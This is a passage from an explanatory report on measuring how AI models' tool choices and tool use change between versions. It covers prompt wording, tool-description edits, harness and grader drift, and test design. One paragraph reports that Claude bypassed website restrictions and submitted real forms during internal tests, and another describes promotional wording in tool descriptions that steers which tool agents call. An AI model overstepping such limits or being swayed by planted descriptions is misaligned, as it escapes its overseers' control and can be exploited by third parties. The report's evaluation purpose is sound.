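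The most stable choices were GitHub Actions, which automatically tests and releases code, and Stripe, which handles payments. Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions in all 55 picks in its category and Stripe in all 21. Vitest, a JavaScript testing library, had a 59% share in both studies. Ong and Vikati argue that models now replace products that are thin layers over simple code, such as a cache, and keep those that would be hard to rebuild. This fits Stripe, since a coding agent can't write its own payment network. But it fits less well with other results, such as Fable 5 building its own authentication more often, even though homemade authentication code is risky.

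Some categories changed even though their top pick stayed the same. shadcn/ui remained the most frequently chosen component library, but its share of picks fell from 90% to 52%. Fable 5 always chose shadcn/ui on the Next.js project and always chose Mantine, a rival library, on the invoicing app. A tester who compares only the top pick in each category would miss the complete switch on the invoicing app.

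Ong and Vikati also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 248 prompts, using each model's most common pick. The models' picks matched 95% of the time on whether to build or adopt a product, and 80% of the time on the exact pick. Ong and Vikati attribute the whole gap to looser preferences between brands. However, any exact match is also a match on whether to build, so the first figure can't be lower than the second.

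The 80% agreement should also be compared with how often a model agrees with itself, which is only about 81% of the time between single runs. The most common of three picks is more stable than a single pick, so some of the disagreement between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is probably real. In one of the report's examples, a prompt asked for a feature flag service. Fable 5 chose PostHog in all nine runs, while Opus 4.8 chose PostHog in five, LaunchDarkly in three and Statsig in one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

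### Claude Code and Codex on the same prompts

Tool choice can differ more between two developers' agents than between model versions. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave 60 new prompts to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3. The prompts covered 12 categories and five projects. Running each combination three times produced 735 responses per agent.

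The agents had the same top pick in seven categories. In six of those it was custom code, which made up 33% of Claude Code's picks and 28% of Codex's. The largest gap was in the choice of program to run JavaScript. Claude Code recommended Bun in 19 of 30 responses, while Codex recommended it in 4 and usually preferred the older Node.js. For feature flags, Codex chose Statsig in 20 of 75 responses. Claude Code never chose it but mentioned it in 21.

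Anthropic owns Bun and OpenAI owns Statsig. Ong points out that this doesn't prove either company steered its agent, since documentation, training data or system prompts could produce the same pattern. The comparison also changes the model and the harness together, so it can't separate their effects.

The 33% for Opus 4.6 isn't comparable to the 13.7% it scored in February, because the March prompts covered different categories and projects, and Claude Code had moved to version 2.1.78. Ong also counted any response in which the agent wrote code as custom code, whatever products it mentioned. The labeling was more careful this time. A simple pattern-matching program made the first set of labels, and a spot check suggested that about 90% were right. Ong then had all 1,470 responses reviewed by hand, which led to 224 corrections, or 15%, more than the spot check had suggested.

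### Parallel tool calls in FrogNano

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison of versions, this time of tool calls, in *FrogNano*. They trained a small Microsoft research model for coding in five rounds and saved a version after each one. Every version worked in the same harness, which has five tools: one each to read, write, edit and find files, and one to run shell commands.

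The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its successful attempts become more likely. Each round used about 300 artificial programming tasks, chosen so that the current version would succeed on some attempts and fail on others. On the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, the share of bugs fixed rose from 49.1% after the first round to 61.5% after the fifth.

Over the same rounds, the model largely stopped making parallel calls (several tool calls in one reply). They were most common after the second round, and the final version made them only 1.71% of the time. The model can still fix bugs, but reading three files one at a time takes three steps instead of one.

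Kim and colleagues tried to restore the behavior with extra training on attempts that contained several calls in one reply. The average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6, and the share of bugs solved fell slightly, to 59.6%. A developer who pays for each step, or has users waiting, might prefer the retrained version.

The paper doesn't establish why the parallel calls disappeared. The reward depended on passing the tests and, from the third round, on keeping the model's output short. It gave no direct credit for combining several calls in one step, so training gave the model little incentive to keep doing so.

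FrogNano has only 4 billion parameters and its developers trained it only on programming tasks, so the same loss may not occur in a large commercial model. But the developers could compare every intermediate version in one harness on the same tasks, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial model. Counting the calls in each reply is also easy if a pipeline stores complete traces, and it doesn't require deciding which call was the main one.

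## How much does tool choice depend on the wording of prompts and tool descriptions?

Giving two model versions the same prompt makes their results comparable, but it tests only one wording. If the new version calls a tool less often, it may have become less likely to use the tool in general, or only when the request is worded that way. Repeating the same prompt can't show which explanation is correct.

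Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave open-weight models questions about molecules, networks and other subjects, along with software tools that could help answer them. Each question came in five wordings, none of which mentioned the tools. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of runs when the wording asked for the answer alone, and in at least 61% under each of the other four. Without the phrase about the answer's format, it called a tool under every wording. In the next generation, Qwen3, the models with 14 billion parameters or more called a tool under almost every wording. A comparison of the two generations would therefore show a much larger rise in tool use with the answer-only wording than with another wording.

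### Why a small rewording changes the score

In one example, researchers asked Qwen3-8B how many heavy atoms a molecule has, using five different wordings. Under four of them, the model called the atom-counting tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose without calling the tool and got the answer wrong. When the researchers included the tool's result in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

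A model's accuracy under a given wording is

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀),

where c is the share of runs with a call, a₁ is the accuracy of those runs and a₀ is the accuracy of the rest. On the molecule questions, a₁ was at least 97%. If a₀ were 45%, a wording that cut the share of runs with a call from 100% to 60% would lower accuracy from 97% to 76%, even though the model handled the tool as well as before.

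Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much wording changed the gap between two models by calculating the gap under each wording and subtracting the smallest from the largest. On the molecule questions, the median change was 17 points when the models had to call the tool and 2 points when the prompt supplied its result. In 4 of 15 pairs of models, each model led by more than 5 points under at least one wording. No pair reversed like this without tools. The wordings that reduced calls also differed between models, so a tester can't solve the problem by finding one safe wording.

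Most of these results come from a setup where the model writes tool calls as plain text. With the models' built-in format for tool calls, which most pipelines use, the three models tested called a tool in every run on the molecule questions. But on questions about financial tables, where the tools return only intermediate values, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the wording, even with the built-in format.

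Prompt wording can change other behavior just as much. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes a small test of agents working without a set goal. A Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Each figure comes from ten runs, but a gap between 0% and 100% would very rarely arise by chance.

### Advertising in a tool description

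The tool description is also part of the model's input. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took requests from the Berkeley leaderboard that one tool could answer and added a duplicate of that tool. The duplicate differed only in its description and the number at the end of its name. They ran every request with the tools in both orders, because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B never used the tool listed second.

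The table shows how many times as often each model used the tool with the edited description as the one with the original:

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is the most effective function and should be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says it is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Says Google developed it | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
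| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Six edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The share of requests that GPT-4.1 handled correctly stayed close to 80% throughout.

The tenfold effect did not hold for every model. Averaged over ten models, the tool with the combined edits was used only about three times as often as the original. OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 45% of cases and the original in 38%, although the "most effective" sentence alone had won by 87% to 0%. Adding "Trusted by OpenAI" gave a tool a small advantage with GPT-4.1 (62% to 48%) and a much larger one with o4-mini (76% to 9%). A few words of advertising in an unchanged description can therefore favor a tool with one model version and not with the next, which a tester would see as a change in preference.

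### Favorite services and favorite positions

Blankenstein and colleagues used real descriptions of interchangeable services instead of edited copies. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each of the five services came first once. They then calculated their bias measure δ, the distance from an even split, once for the services and once for the positions in the list:

| Model | Service bias | Position bias |
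|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

A model that always chose the first service in the list would score 0 for service bias and 0.8 for position bias. One that always chose the same service would score the reverse. Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two scores, but both models would get 0.4, so the average could stay the same even if a new version switched completely from one bias to the other.

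Larger Qwen3 models were less biased, and bias dropped noticeably at 32 billion parameters. Rewording the system prompt changed which services GPT-3.5 preferred but didn't remove the bias. Training data can also create a preference. After further training on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service, Qwen3-8B chose that service in 12.8% of runs, up from 0.6%.

The proposed remedy has a smaller model list the services that can do the job, then picks one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the average of the two bias scores from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate check, 99.6% of the services that the smaller model listed were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. The method makes sense for a product that should treat services evenly. A tester studying a model's preferences would have to switch it off, because the final choice is random.

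### Do newer models still do this?

Both of those studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five newer models in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and balanced the order.

When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials. Models also tended to call a tool more often when its description explained the parameters.

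Changes to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effects. In a test with two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` field `recipient_id` cut that tool's share to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like an identifier rather than an email address. Giving both fields the same description removed the drop. Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters had little effect, but they scrambled the parameters' descriptions and not their names or structure, so the two findings are compatible.

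When a request clearly requires one tool, models can choose it regardless of its position. When the user asked to copy someone on an email and only one tool had a `cc` field, every model chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second. But if that tool also used `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials, so a preference about field names sometimes kept them from doing the task. Li and colleagues turned the models' thinking off or to its minimum where they could, and the effects might be smaller with it on.

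### When the interface changes

Developers also edit their tools between releases. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, simulated such changes for Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra, similar tool | 75.7% | 71.0% |
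| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The first two drops were only four tasks and two tasks, and may be due to chance, since accuracy before any change varied by up to three tasks between runs. The drop from the extra tool was 14 tasks. In a separate test with more aggressive changes, GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

These results are compatible with the large effects of editing descriptions. Before the extra tool appeared, each task had only one tool, so a worse description couldn't make the model choose a competing tool. A tester who adds a tool to the list should rerun the old model version with the longer list before comparing it with the new version.

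### Rephrasing a request for software

The wording of a request also affects which software a model picks. In their February 2026 study of Claude Code, Ong and Vikati phrased the request for each kind of software in five ways and counted how many led to the same top pick. They report an average of 76%, although the scores they list for each category imply 74% at most. All five phrasings led to the same top pick for payments and databases, but no more than two did for caching, background jobs and three other categories.

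Some of this variation is chance, since the picks for caching also varied between identical runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for package managers, which install other software. All three runs of a prompt agreed 93% of the time, yet only three of the five phrasings shared a top pick. On both web projects, pnpm made up exactly 60% of each model's picks, as it would if three phrasings always led to pnpm and two never did. Ong and Vikati nevertheless list package managers among the categories that rephrasing affects least. Testing only one of those phrasings could give a precise but misleading result, even over a hundred runs.

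### The same questions in Chinese

In July 2026, Ong and Vikati asked three coding agents the same 60 questions in English and Chinese. They ran each question in two to five projects, twice per agent, for 1,860 responses in total.

| Agent and model | Top pick changed with the language | Top pick changed between identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 47.2% | 29.6% |
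| ZCode, GLM-5.2 | 60.9% | 34.9% |

Much of the first column is ordinary variation, especially for Claude, so the direction of the changes is better evidence. Companies that mainly serve China received under 2% of each agent's picks in English and 20% to 31% in Chinese. For text messages, the agents often replaced Twilio with Alibaba's service or included both.

Translating a question can also change the best answer, because the language hints at where the user's customers are. Recommending a Chinese messaging service may be good advice for someone asking in Chinese, so the comparison doesn't test sensitivity to wording alone. The language can also change how similar two models look. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had the same top pick for 62.7% of the English questions and 48.8% of the Chinese ones.

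### A test with several fixed phrasings

A tester can cover more wordings and keep the test repeatable by writing several phrasings of each task and reusing them unchanged. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) uses one main prompt and three neutral rewordings, keeps everything else the same, and reports the lowest and highest score for each task.

For a test of office chores with two interchangeable calendar tools, the design could look like this:

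```
20 tasks
x 5 phrasings of each task
x 2 tool orders
x 2 repeats
= 400 runs per version, 800 for two versions
```

Running one phrasing of each task 20 times would also take 400 runs, so testing several phrasings with fewer repeats of each requires no extra runs. With five tools, each phrasing could run once with each tool listed first, for 500 runs per version.

All phrasings of a task should contain the same facts and the same instructions about answer format, since a phrase such as "answer only" can suppress tool calls. If every task is written in the same five styles, the tester can compare styles as well as tasks. Both model versions should also receive the tools in the same orders, following a fixed schedule.

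To measure the effect of order or wording alone, the tester can give the two calendar tools identical parameters and descriptions, and neutral names such as `calendar_kx` and `calendar_rb`. If the descriptions have to differ, they should be about the same length. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a preregistered study of praise in tool descriptions, adds neutral filler for this purpose. Neutral names also remove any preference for a brand. To test for that preference, the tester needs the real names, and a second set of runs with neutral names would show how much the real names matter. The second set doubles the total to 800 runs per version.

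Here are invented results for the share of runs in which each version looks up a contact before acting. Each percentage is based on 80 runs:

| Style of request | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 95% | 65% | −30 |
| Polite request | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| Short notes | 60% | 90% | +30 |
| Statement of a need | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Question | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| All five | 84% | 85% | +1 |

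A tester who used only direct orders would report a serious regression, and one who used only short notes would report a large improvement. Pooling the results hides both changes, but users who write direct orders would still notice the regression. The pooled figure also weights each style equally, though real users may not use them equally often.

The separate rows are less precise than the total. By the sample-size formula given earlier, 400 runs per version are enough to detect a fall from 90% to about 83%, while 80 runs can detect only a fall to about 72% or lower. Both figures assume independent runs, so in practice a fall would have to be somewhat larger to be detected. Five phrasings also don't cover everything a user might type. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski went from five wordings to ten, the range on the molecule questions nearly tripled for the typical pair of models.

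### Replacing old prompts

A frozen set of prompts eventually goes out of date. Both model versions may behave identically on every prompt, users may start asking for different things, or published prompts may end up in a new model's training data. The tester should add or replace prompts only between comparisons and give the new set its own version number.

Results from the two sets can't be plotted directly on the same chart. For example, a line through Opus 4.6's custom-code shares in Amplifying's February and March studies would rise steeply, even though the model hadn't changed.

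The tester links the two prompt sets by running both on one model, in the same harness and at about the same time. Suppose the current version looks up contacts in 88% of runs with the old prompts and 80% with the new ones. If the next version scores 82% on the new prompts, it has improved by two points, although comparing it with the old prompts' 88% would suggest a six-point drop. With the design above, linking the sets takes 800 runs, or 400 if recent results for the old set are still usable.

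Adding the eight-point difference to every later score would continue the old chart accurately only if the new prompts lowered every version's score equally, which is doubtful when models respond so differently to wording. The tester can check this by running both sets of prompts on both versions, which takes 1,600 runs. If the change between versions differs between the two sets, the tester should report both results and start a new chart.

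## What else can change between two test runs besides the model?

If a tester compares the old model's traces from September with the new model's traces from December, more than the model may have changed in those three months. The provider may have changed what runs behind a model name, the harness may have updated automatically, and the grader, tasks or web pages may be different. Any of these changes can look like a difference between the models, or cancel out a real one.

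### The model behind the name

The best-known example of a familiar model changing its behavior is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, where Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. They gave each snapshot 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June.

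The answers suggest that accuracy fell for a narrower reason than a loss of mathematical ability. The June snapshot skipped the step-by-step reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, meaning not prime. (The paper's text gives 99.7%, but the two figures it adds, 49.9 and 48.8, come to 98.7.) That snapshot would have scored nearly 100% on a test of only composite numbers and about 2% on a test of only primes. Without the instruction to think step by step, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

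Both snapshots had dates in their names, so developers could tell them apart. An alias can stay the same when the model behind it changes. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which OpenAI can point to a different model. In the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

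*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports opposite results a month apart under the same model name, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, even though dated names are supposed to prevent such changes. In the experiment, an agent learns which of 11 prompting strategies to use. GPT-4o compares the agent's answer with one written under a fixed strategy, and the agent shifts toward the strategies that win. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task changed the strategies the agent then learned for another. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong. Eight repetitions in May 2026 averaged 1.18, while eight in June all scored exactly 0.

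Liu's calls went through a third-party proxy, which could have changed between runs. Liu infers that the model was silently updated and calls this "the only plausible explanation", but some of the paper's own evidence suggests another cause. When Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 through a different service, the strong effect returned, with no zeros in five repetitions. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks, or the two services would have had to be running different versions.

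The exact zeros are odd too. The agent picks strategies partly at random, so repetitions should differ slightly even if the grader has no preferences. Zeros throughout would be easier to explain if the agent had stopped learning, perhaps because the proxy was returning errors. The raw responses might show whether this happened.

To catch this kind of change early, a tester can run the same small set of items at the start and end of every batch. Sunkavalli (2026) did this with 12 student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of 12 models that grade writing. Each model scored the essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. The only problem this revealed was that Claude Sonnet 4 had stopped answering because its provider had restricted access to it as a legacy model. Sunkavalli notes that anyone would have noticed this failure without the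 check, which is meant for subtler changes.

For tool use, the items could be a dozen prompts for which the tester already knows how often the model makes each call. Each prompt needs several runs. Sending the requests straight to the provider rules out the proxy as a cause.

### The harness and the machine

Coding agents run programs, so the computer they work on can affect their scores. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done in a command-line terminal, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed it to go over briefly.

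For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource limits. These are three of them:

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly as recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within chance |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

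Raising the resource limit to three times the recommendation prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources let the agent do new things, such as install large packages or run tests that need a lot of memory.

The test machine's memory limit can change how a model's choice of software affects its results. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of Python data packages and, under a tight limit, ran out of memory before writing any code. Other models wrote the calculations themselves using only Python's standard library. If an old version writes its own code and a new one installs the packages, the new version will look worse on a machine with little memory and perhaps no different on one with plenty.

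The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads under 3 points until the two setups are documented and matched. It has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this.

Other features of a machine can change what an agent picks. Many harnesses include the operating system's name and the working folder's path in the system prompt. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test that gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several chose .NET, Microsoft's development platform, on Windows but Python or Node.js on Linux.

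In another test, Microsoft looked at which cloud service an agent prefers when the prompt doesn't name one. The agent picked Azure, but the test was running under a user account called `azureuser`, so the word "azure" appeared in every file path. The testers couldn't tell whether the agent preferred Azure or had picked up the hint. When folders had names such as `poc`, short for "proof of concept", agents treated the work as disposable and skipped things like authentication. Microsoft gives no counts, so the size of these effects is unknown. Such hints affect open-ended prompts the most, because a prompt that specifies the technology usually overrides them.

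A developer's computer often also runs a language server, a program that flags errors in code as it is written. An agent that receives these warnings can correct a mistake before the user sees it. On a test machine without a language server, the same agent may not find the mistake until the code fails to build, and then it needs extra steps to fix it.

Harnesses also update themselves, and an update can change the system prompt or shorten the tool descriptions without anyone noticing. Amplifying's February and June results may differ partly for this reason. A tester can switch off automatic updates and run everything in a container (a sealed software environment that starts out the same each time) with a neutral user name and folder, such as `/workspace/project`. The container should resemble the systems that the product's users have, because even a carefully controlled result from Linux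 may not apply to customers on Windows.

### The grader

If a model does the grading, its version matters too. Sunkavalli's 12 models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study included five pairs of older and newer graders, and in every pair the average score for the same essays changed by more than chance would explain:

| Older and newer grader | Change in average score |
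|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its students' scores fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. The usual check on a grader, its correlation with human scores, does little to detect such a shift. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Averaging repeated gradings doesn't help either, because a harsh grader gives consistently low scores.

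It helps to have the old and new graders score the same fixed set of items. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Calibrating each version against 100 essays scored by people reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points. Sunkavalli tried these remedies after the planned analysis, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the shifts.

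The same model update can make a grader better with one prompt and worse with another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. One prompt asked for the grade directly, while the other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a fixed list of questions about the query. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with human graders on the 2019 queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the list of questions.

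A better average score can also hide new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but with the direct prompt it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large, because exact agreement varied by less than 0.1 points when Yu and colleagues ran the related Gemini Flash models three times each.

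Neither study graded tool calls. A fixed rule that checks whether `get_contact` came before the booking gives the same answer every time, but a model that judges whether a web search was necessary is making the same kind of judgment as one that judges whether a passage is relevant. To check whether a new grader judges differently, the tester can keep 50 to 100 stored traces with human labels and have each new grader label them again. If the labels shift, the new grader should grade the traces from both model versions.

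### The tasks

Benchmarks change when their developers correct mistakes. τ³-bench, a successor to the customer service test τ-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes. These are welcome because the original's airline tasks had known errors, but scores from before and after the fixes come from different tests.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and ten of them have answer keys that no correct run can match. The old model passes 72 tasks. After the developers correct the ten keys, the same behavior would score 80. If the new model scores 80 on the corrected benchmark, comparing the published scores gives an eight-point improvement, although the models perform equally well on it.

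If only the answer key has changed, the tester can regrade the old model's stored traces. A change to the user's request, the policy, the tools or the starting database means running the old model again, because its stored traces came from the earlier version of the task. The benchmark's name doesn't show which of these changed, so the pipeline should record the exact release and keep a copy of the tasks.

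### The live web

Web pages and search results change between test runs, and the rules for accessing them can change too. In October 2026, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). The restriction covers all internal evaluations until the company is confident that it can monitor its agents (Сизов, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, 2026).

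Anthropic's internal results for web tools from before and after that decision may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model. A model that can't reach live pages may search less, retry more often or answer from memory. Scores can also change, as Claude Opus 4.8's did when Cursor restricted the model's access to the web and the project's history.

Recorded pages avoid most of this, with the bias toward the old model that replay brings. If the test has to use the live web, the tester should run the two versions side by side. A pipeline that finishes all the old model's runs before it starts the new model's gives each of them a different day's web, server load and outages. Moving the loop over models to the inside spreads these differences over both:

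```
for prompt in prompts:
    repeat N times:
        for model in shuffle([old, new]):
            run and save
```

The shuffle prevents the old model from always going first.

### Separating the causes

Good records tell a tester that two things changed at once, but not which of them mattered. A crossed design can answer that by testing each model in each setup. Here are invented results for the share of runs in which the model looks Dave up before booking:

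| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 75% |
| New model | 88% | 74% |

Switching to the new harness lowers the old model's score by 15 points and the new model's by 14, while changing the model within one harness changes the score by only 1 or 2 points. Someone who tested only the old model in the old harness and the new model in the new one would see the score fall from 90% to 74% and probably blame the model.

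If the new model had scored 50% in the new harness instead, the two causes would be interacting, because the new harness would suit the new model much less well than it suits the old model. The effect of changing the model would then depend on the harness, so the tester would have to report the difference between models for each harness. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting an equally large difference between two versions in one setup.

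*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) used this approach in November 2026 to study how AI models review scientific papers. Twenty models, with web search and file tools disabled, rated submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as a vote to accept. In the main sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 82% of the papers it reviewed, and Opus 5.5 voted to accept 12%.

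To find out whether the setup was responsible, Guo changed it in three ways, one at a time. The original prompt told the models that most submissions are rejected and that they should neither inflate nor deflate their scores. One variation removed that sentence, and another replaced it with an explicit acceptance rate of 30%. The third replaced the long system prompt of Claude Code, the harness, with a single line. The last column gives the gap on papers that both versions reviewed:

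| Setup | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| No sentence about scoring | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| 30% acceptance rate stated | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 |

These changes moved either version by at most 25 points, while the gap between the versions ranged from 43 to 79 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen were 71 points apart with the scoring sentence and 63 without it. Repeating the original test moved only one paper across the threshold for each Opus version, so chance can't explain gaps this large. The model version was the main cause of the differences in these comparisons.

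Replacing the system prompt lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate by 25 points but did not change any of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. A tester who tested only Opus 5.5 would have wrongly concluded that the system prompt had no effect on the results.

Guo didn't combine the prompt and harness changes, and changed the harness only for Opus, so this is a partial version of the crossed design. Reviewing papers is also a different task from choosing tools. It is safer to apply the design to tool choice than the numbers, because these results don't imply that tool use changes as much between versions.

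Guo also crossed the critiques with the scorers. After removing all scores and recommendations from the reviews that both Opus versions had written of 79 papers, Guo had each version rate every stripped critique without seeing the paper. In the original reviews, the later version's acceptance rate was 51 points lower, and that difference splits into three parts:

```
-35   the later version's critiques earn lower ratings
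+14   the later version rates the same critique more leniently
-30   the versions differ in how far their votes
      exceed their own ratings of their critiques
---
-51
```

The last part comes mostly from Opus 4.6, which voted to accept 65% of the papers in its full reviews but only 28% when it rated its own stripped critiques. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%. With GPT-6.1 Sol as an outside scorer, the effect of the critiques was also 35 points. The effect of the scorer was less stable. On the 22 papers where Guo tried both methods, Opus 5.5 was 17 points more lenient than Opus 4.6 when it saw only the critique, and 14 points harsher when it saw the paper too.

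A tester can do the same with tool use by having the old and new graders each score the old and new models' traces.

### What to record, and when to rerun the old model

Microsoft recommends attaching a description of the environment to every result. For comparisons of tool use, it should cover at least the following:

| Possible cause | What to record | What to do if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Model name requested and returned, settings, direct connection or proxy, start and end times, results on the fixed check items | Rerun the old model |
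| Harness | Version, full system prompt, tool descriptions, permissions | Rerun the old model |
| Machine | Operating system, user name and folder, installed software, guaranteed memory and shutdown limit, time limits, number of runs at once | Rerun the old model |
| Grader | Model snapshot, full instructions, code version, scores on labeled traces | Regrade both models' traces |
| Tasks | Benchmark release, prompts, starting data, answer keys | Regrade if only the keys changed; otherwise rerun the old model |
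| Outside world | Internet access, sites allowed, pages returned and when | Rerun the old model alongside the new one |

When anything other than the model changes, testers should rerun the old model too, because its stored results are a fair baseline only while the rest of the setup stays the same. This can double the number of runs in a comparison, but a tester can start with a subset of the prompts. If the new results clearly differ from the stored ones, the stored ones are out of date. A small subset could still miss a modest change, even if the results look the same.

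Providers withdraw old models, so rerunning one isn't always possible. The best time to prepare is when the provider announces the retirement date. The tester can then run the old model several times on each prompt in the current setup and keep the complete traces.

Once the old model is no longer available, the tester can try to restore the old setup and run the new model in it. This requires the old harness, container, tasks and recorded tool results, so they are worth archiving. The tester can't restore the live web or the provider's servers as they were six months ago.

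A third model that is still available can give a rough idea of how much the setup matters. The tester runs it in both setups or, if nobody can restore the old one, compares its stored results from the old setup with new runs. An open-weight model works well because the tester can keep the files and no provider can withdraw it. The tester can then subtract the third model's change from the difference between the old and new models, but this assumes that the setup affects all three equally. Guo's system prompt changed one Opus version's result by 25 points and did not change another's.

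Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the essay study. Sunkavalli kept the model's Portuguese scores in the analysis because they were complete, and left its English scores missing rather than substitute another model. A tester who can't fill a gap in the results can likewise end the old series, start a new one with the current model and setup, and avoid attributing differences between the two series to the model.

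## Do newer models misuse tools less when the same scenario is repeated?

Some tool calls are wrong whichever model version makes them. If the user asks the model to book Dave's meeting without emailing anyone, any call to `send_email` breaks that instruction, and a script can count the runs with such a call for each version.

A useful test also gives the model a reason to break the rule. When Dave's address is in the contacts, almost any model will book the meeting without sending an email, so the test won't distinguish two versions. If the address is missing, the model has a reason to email a colleague for it, but it should tell the user that the address is missing instead.

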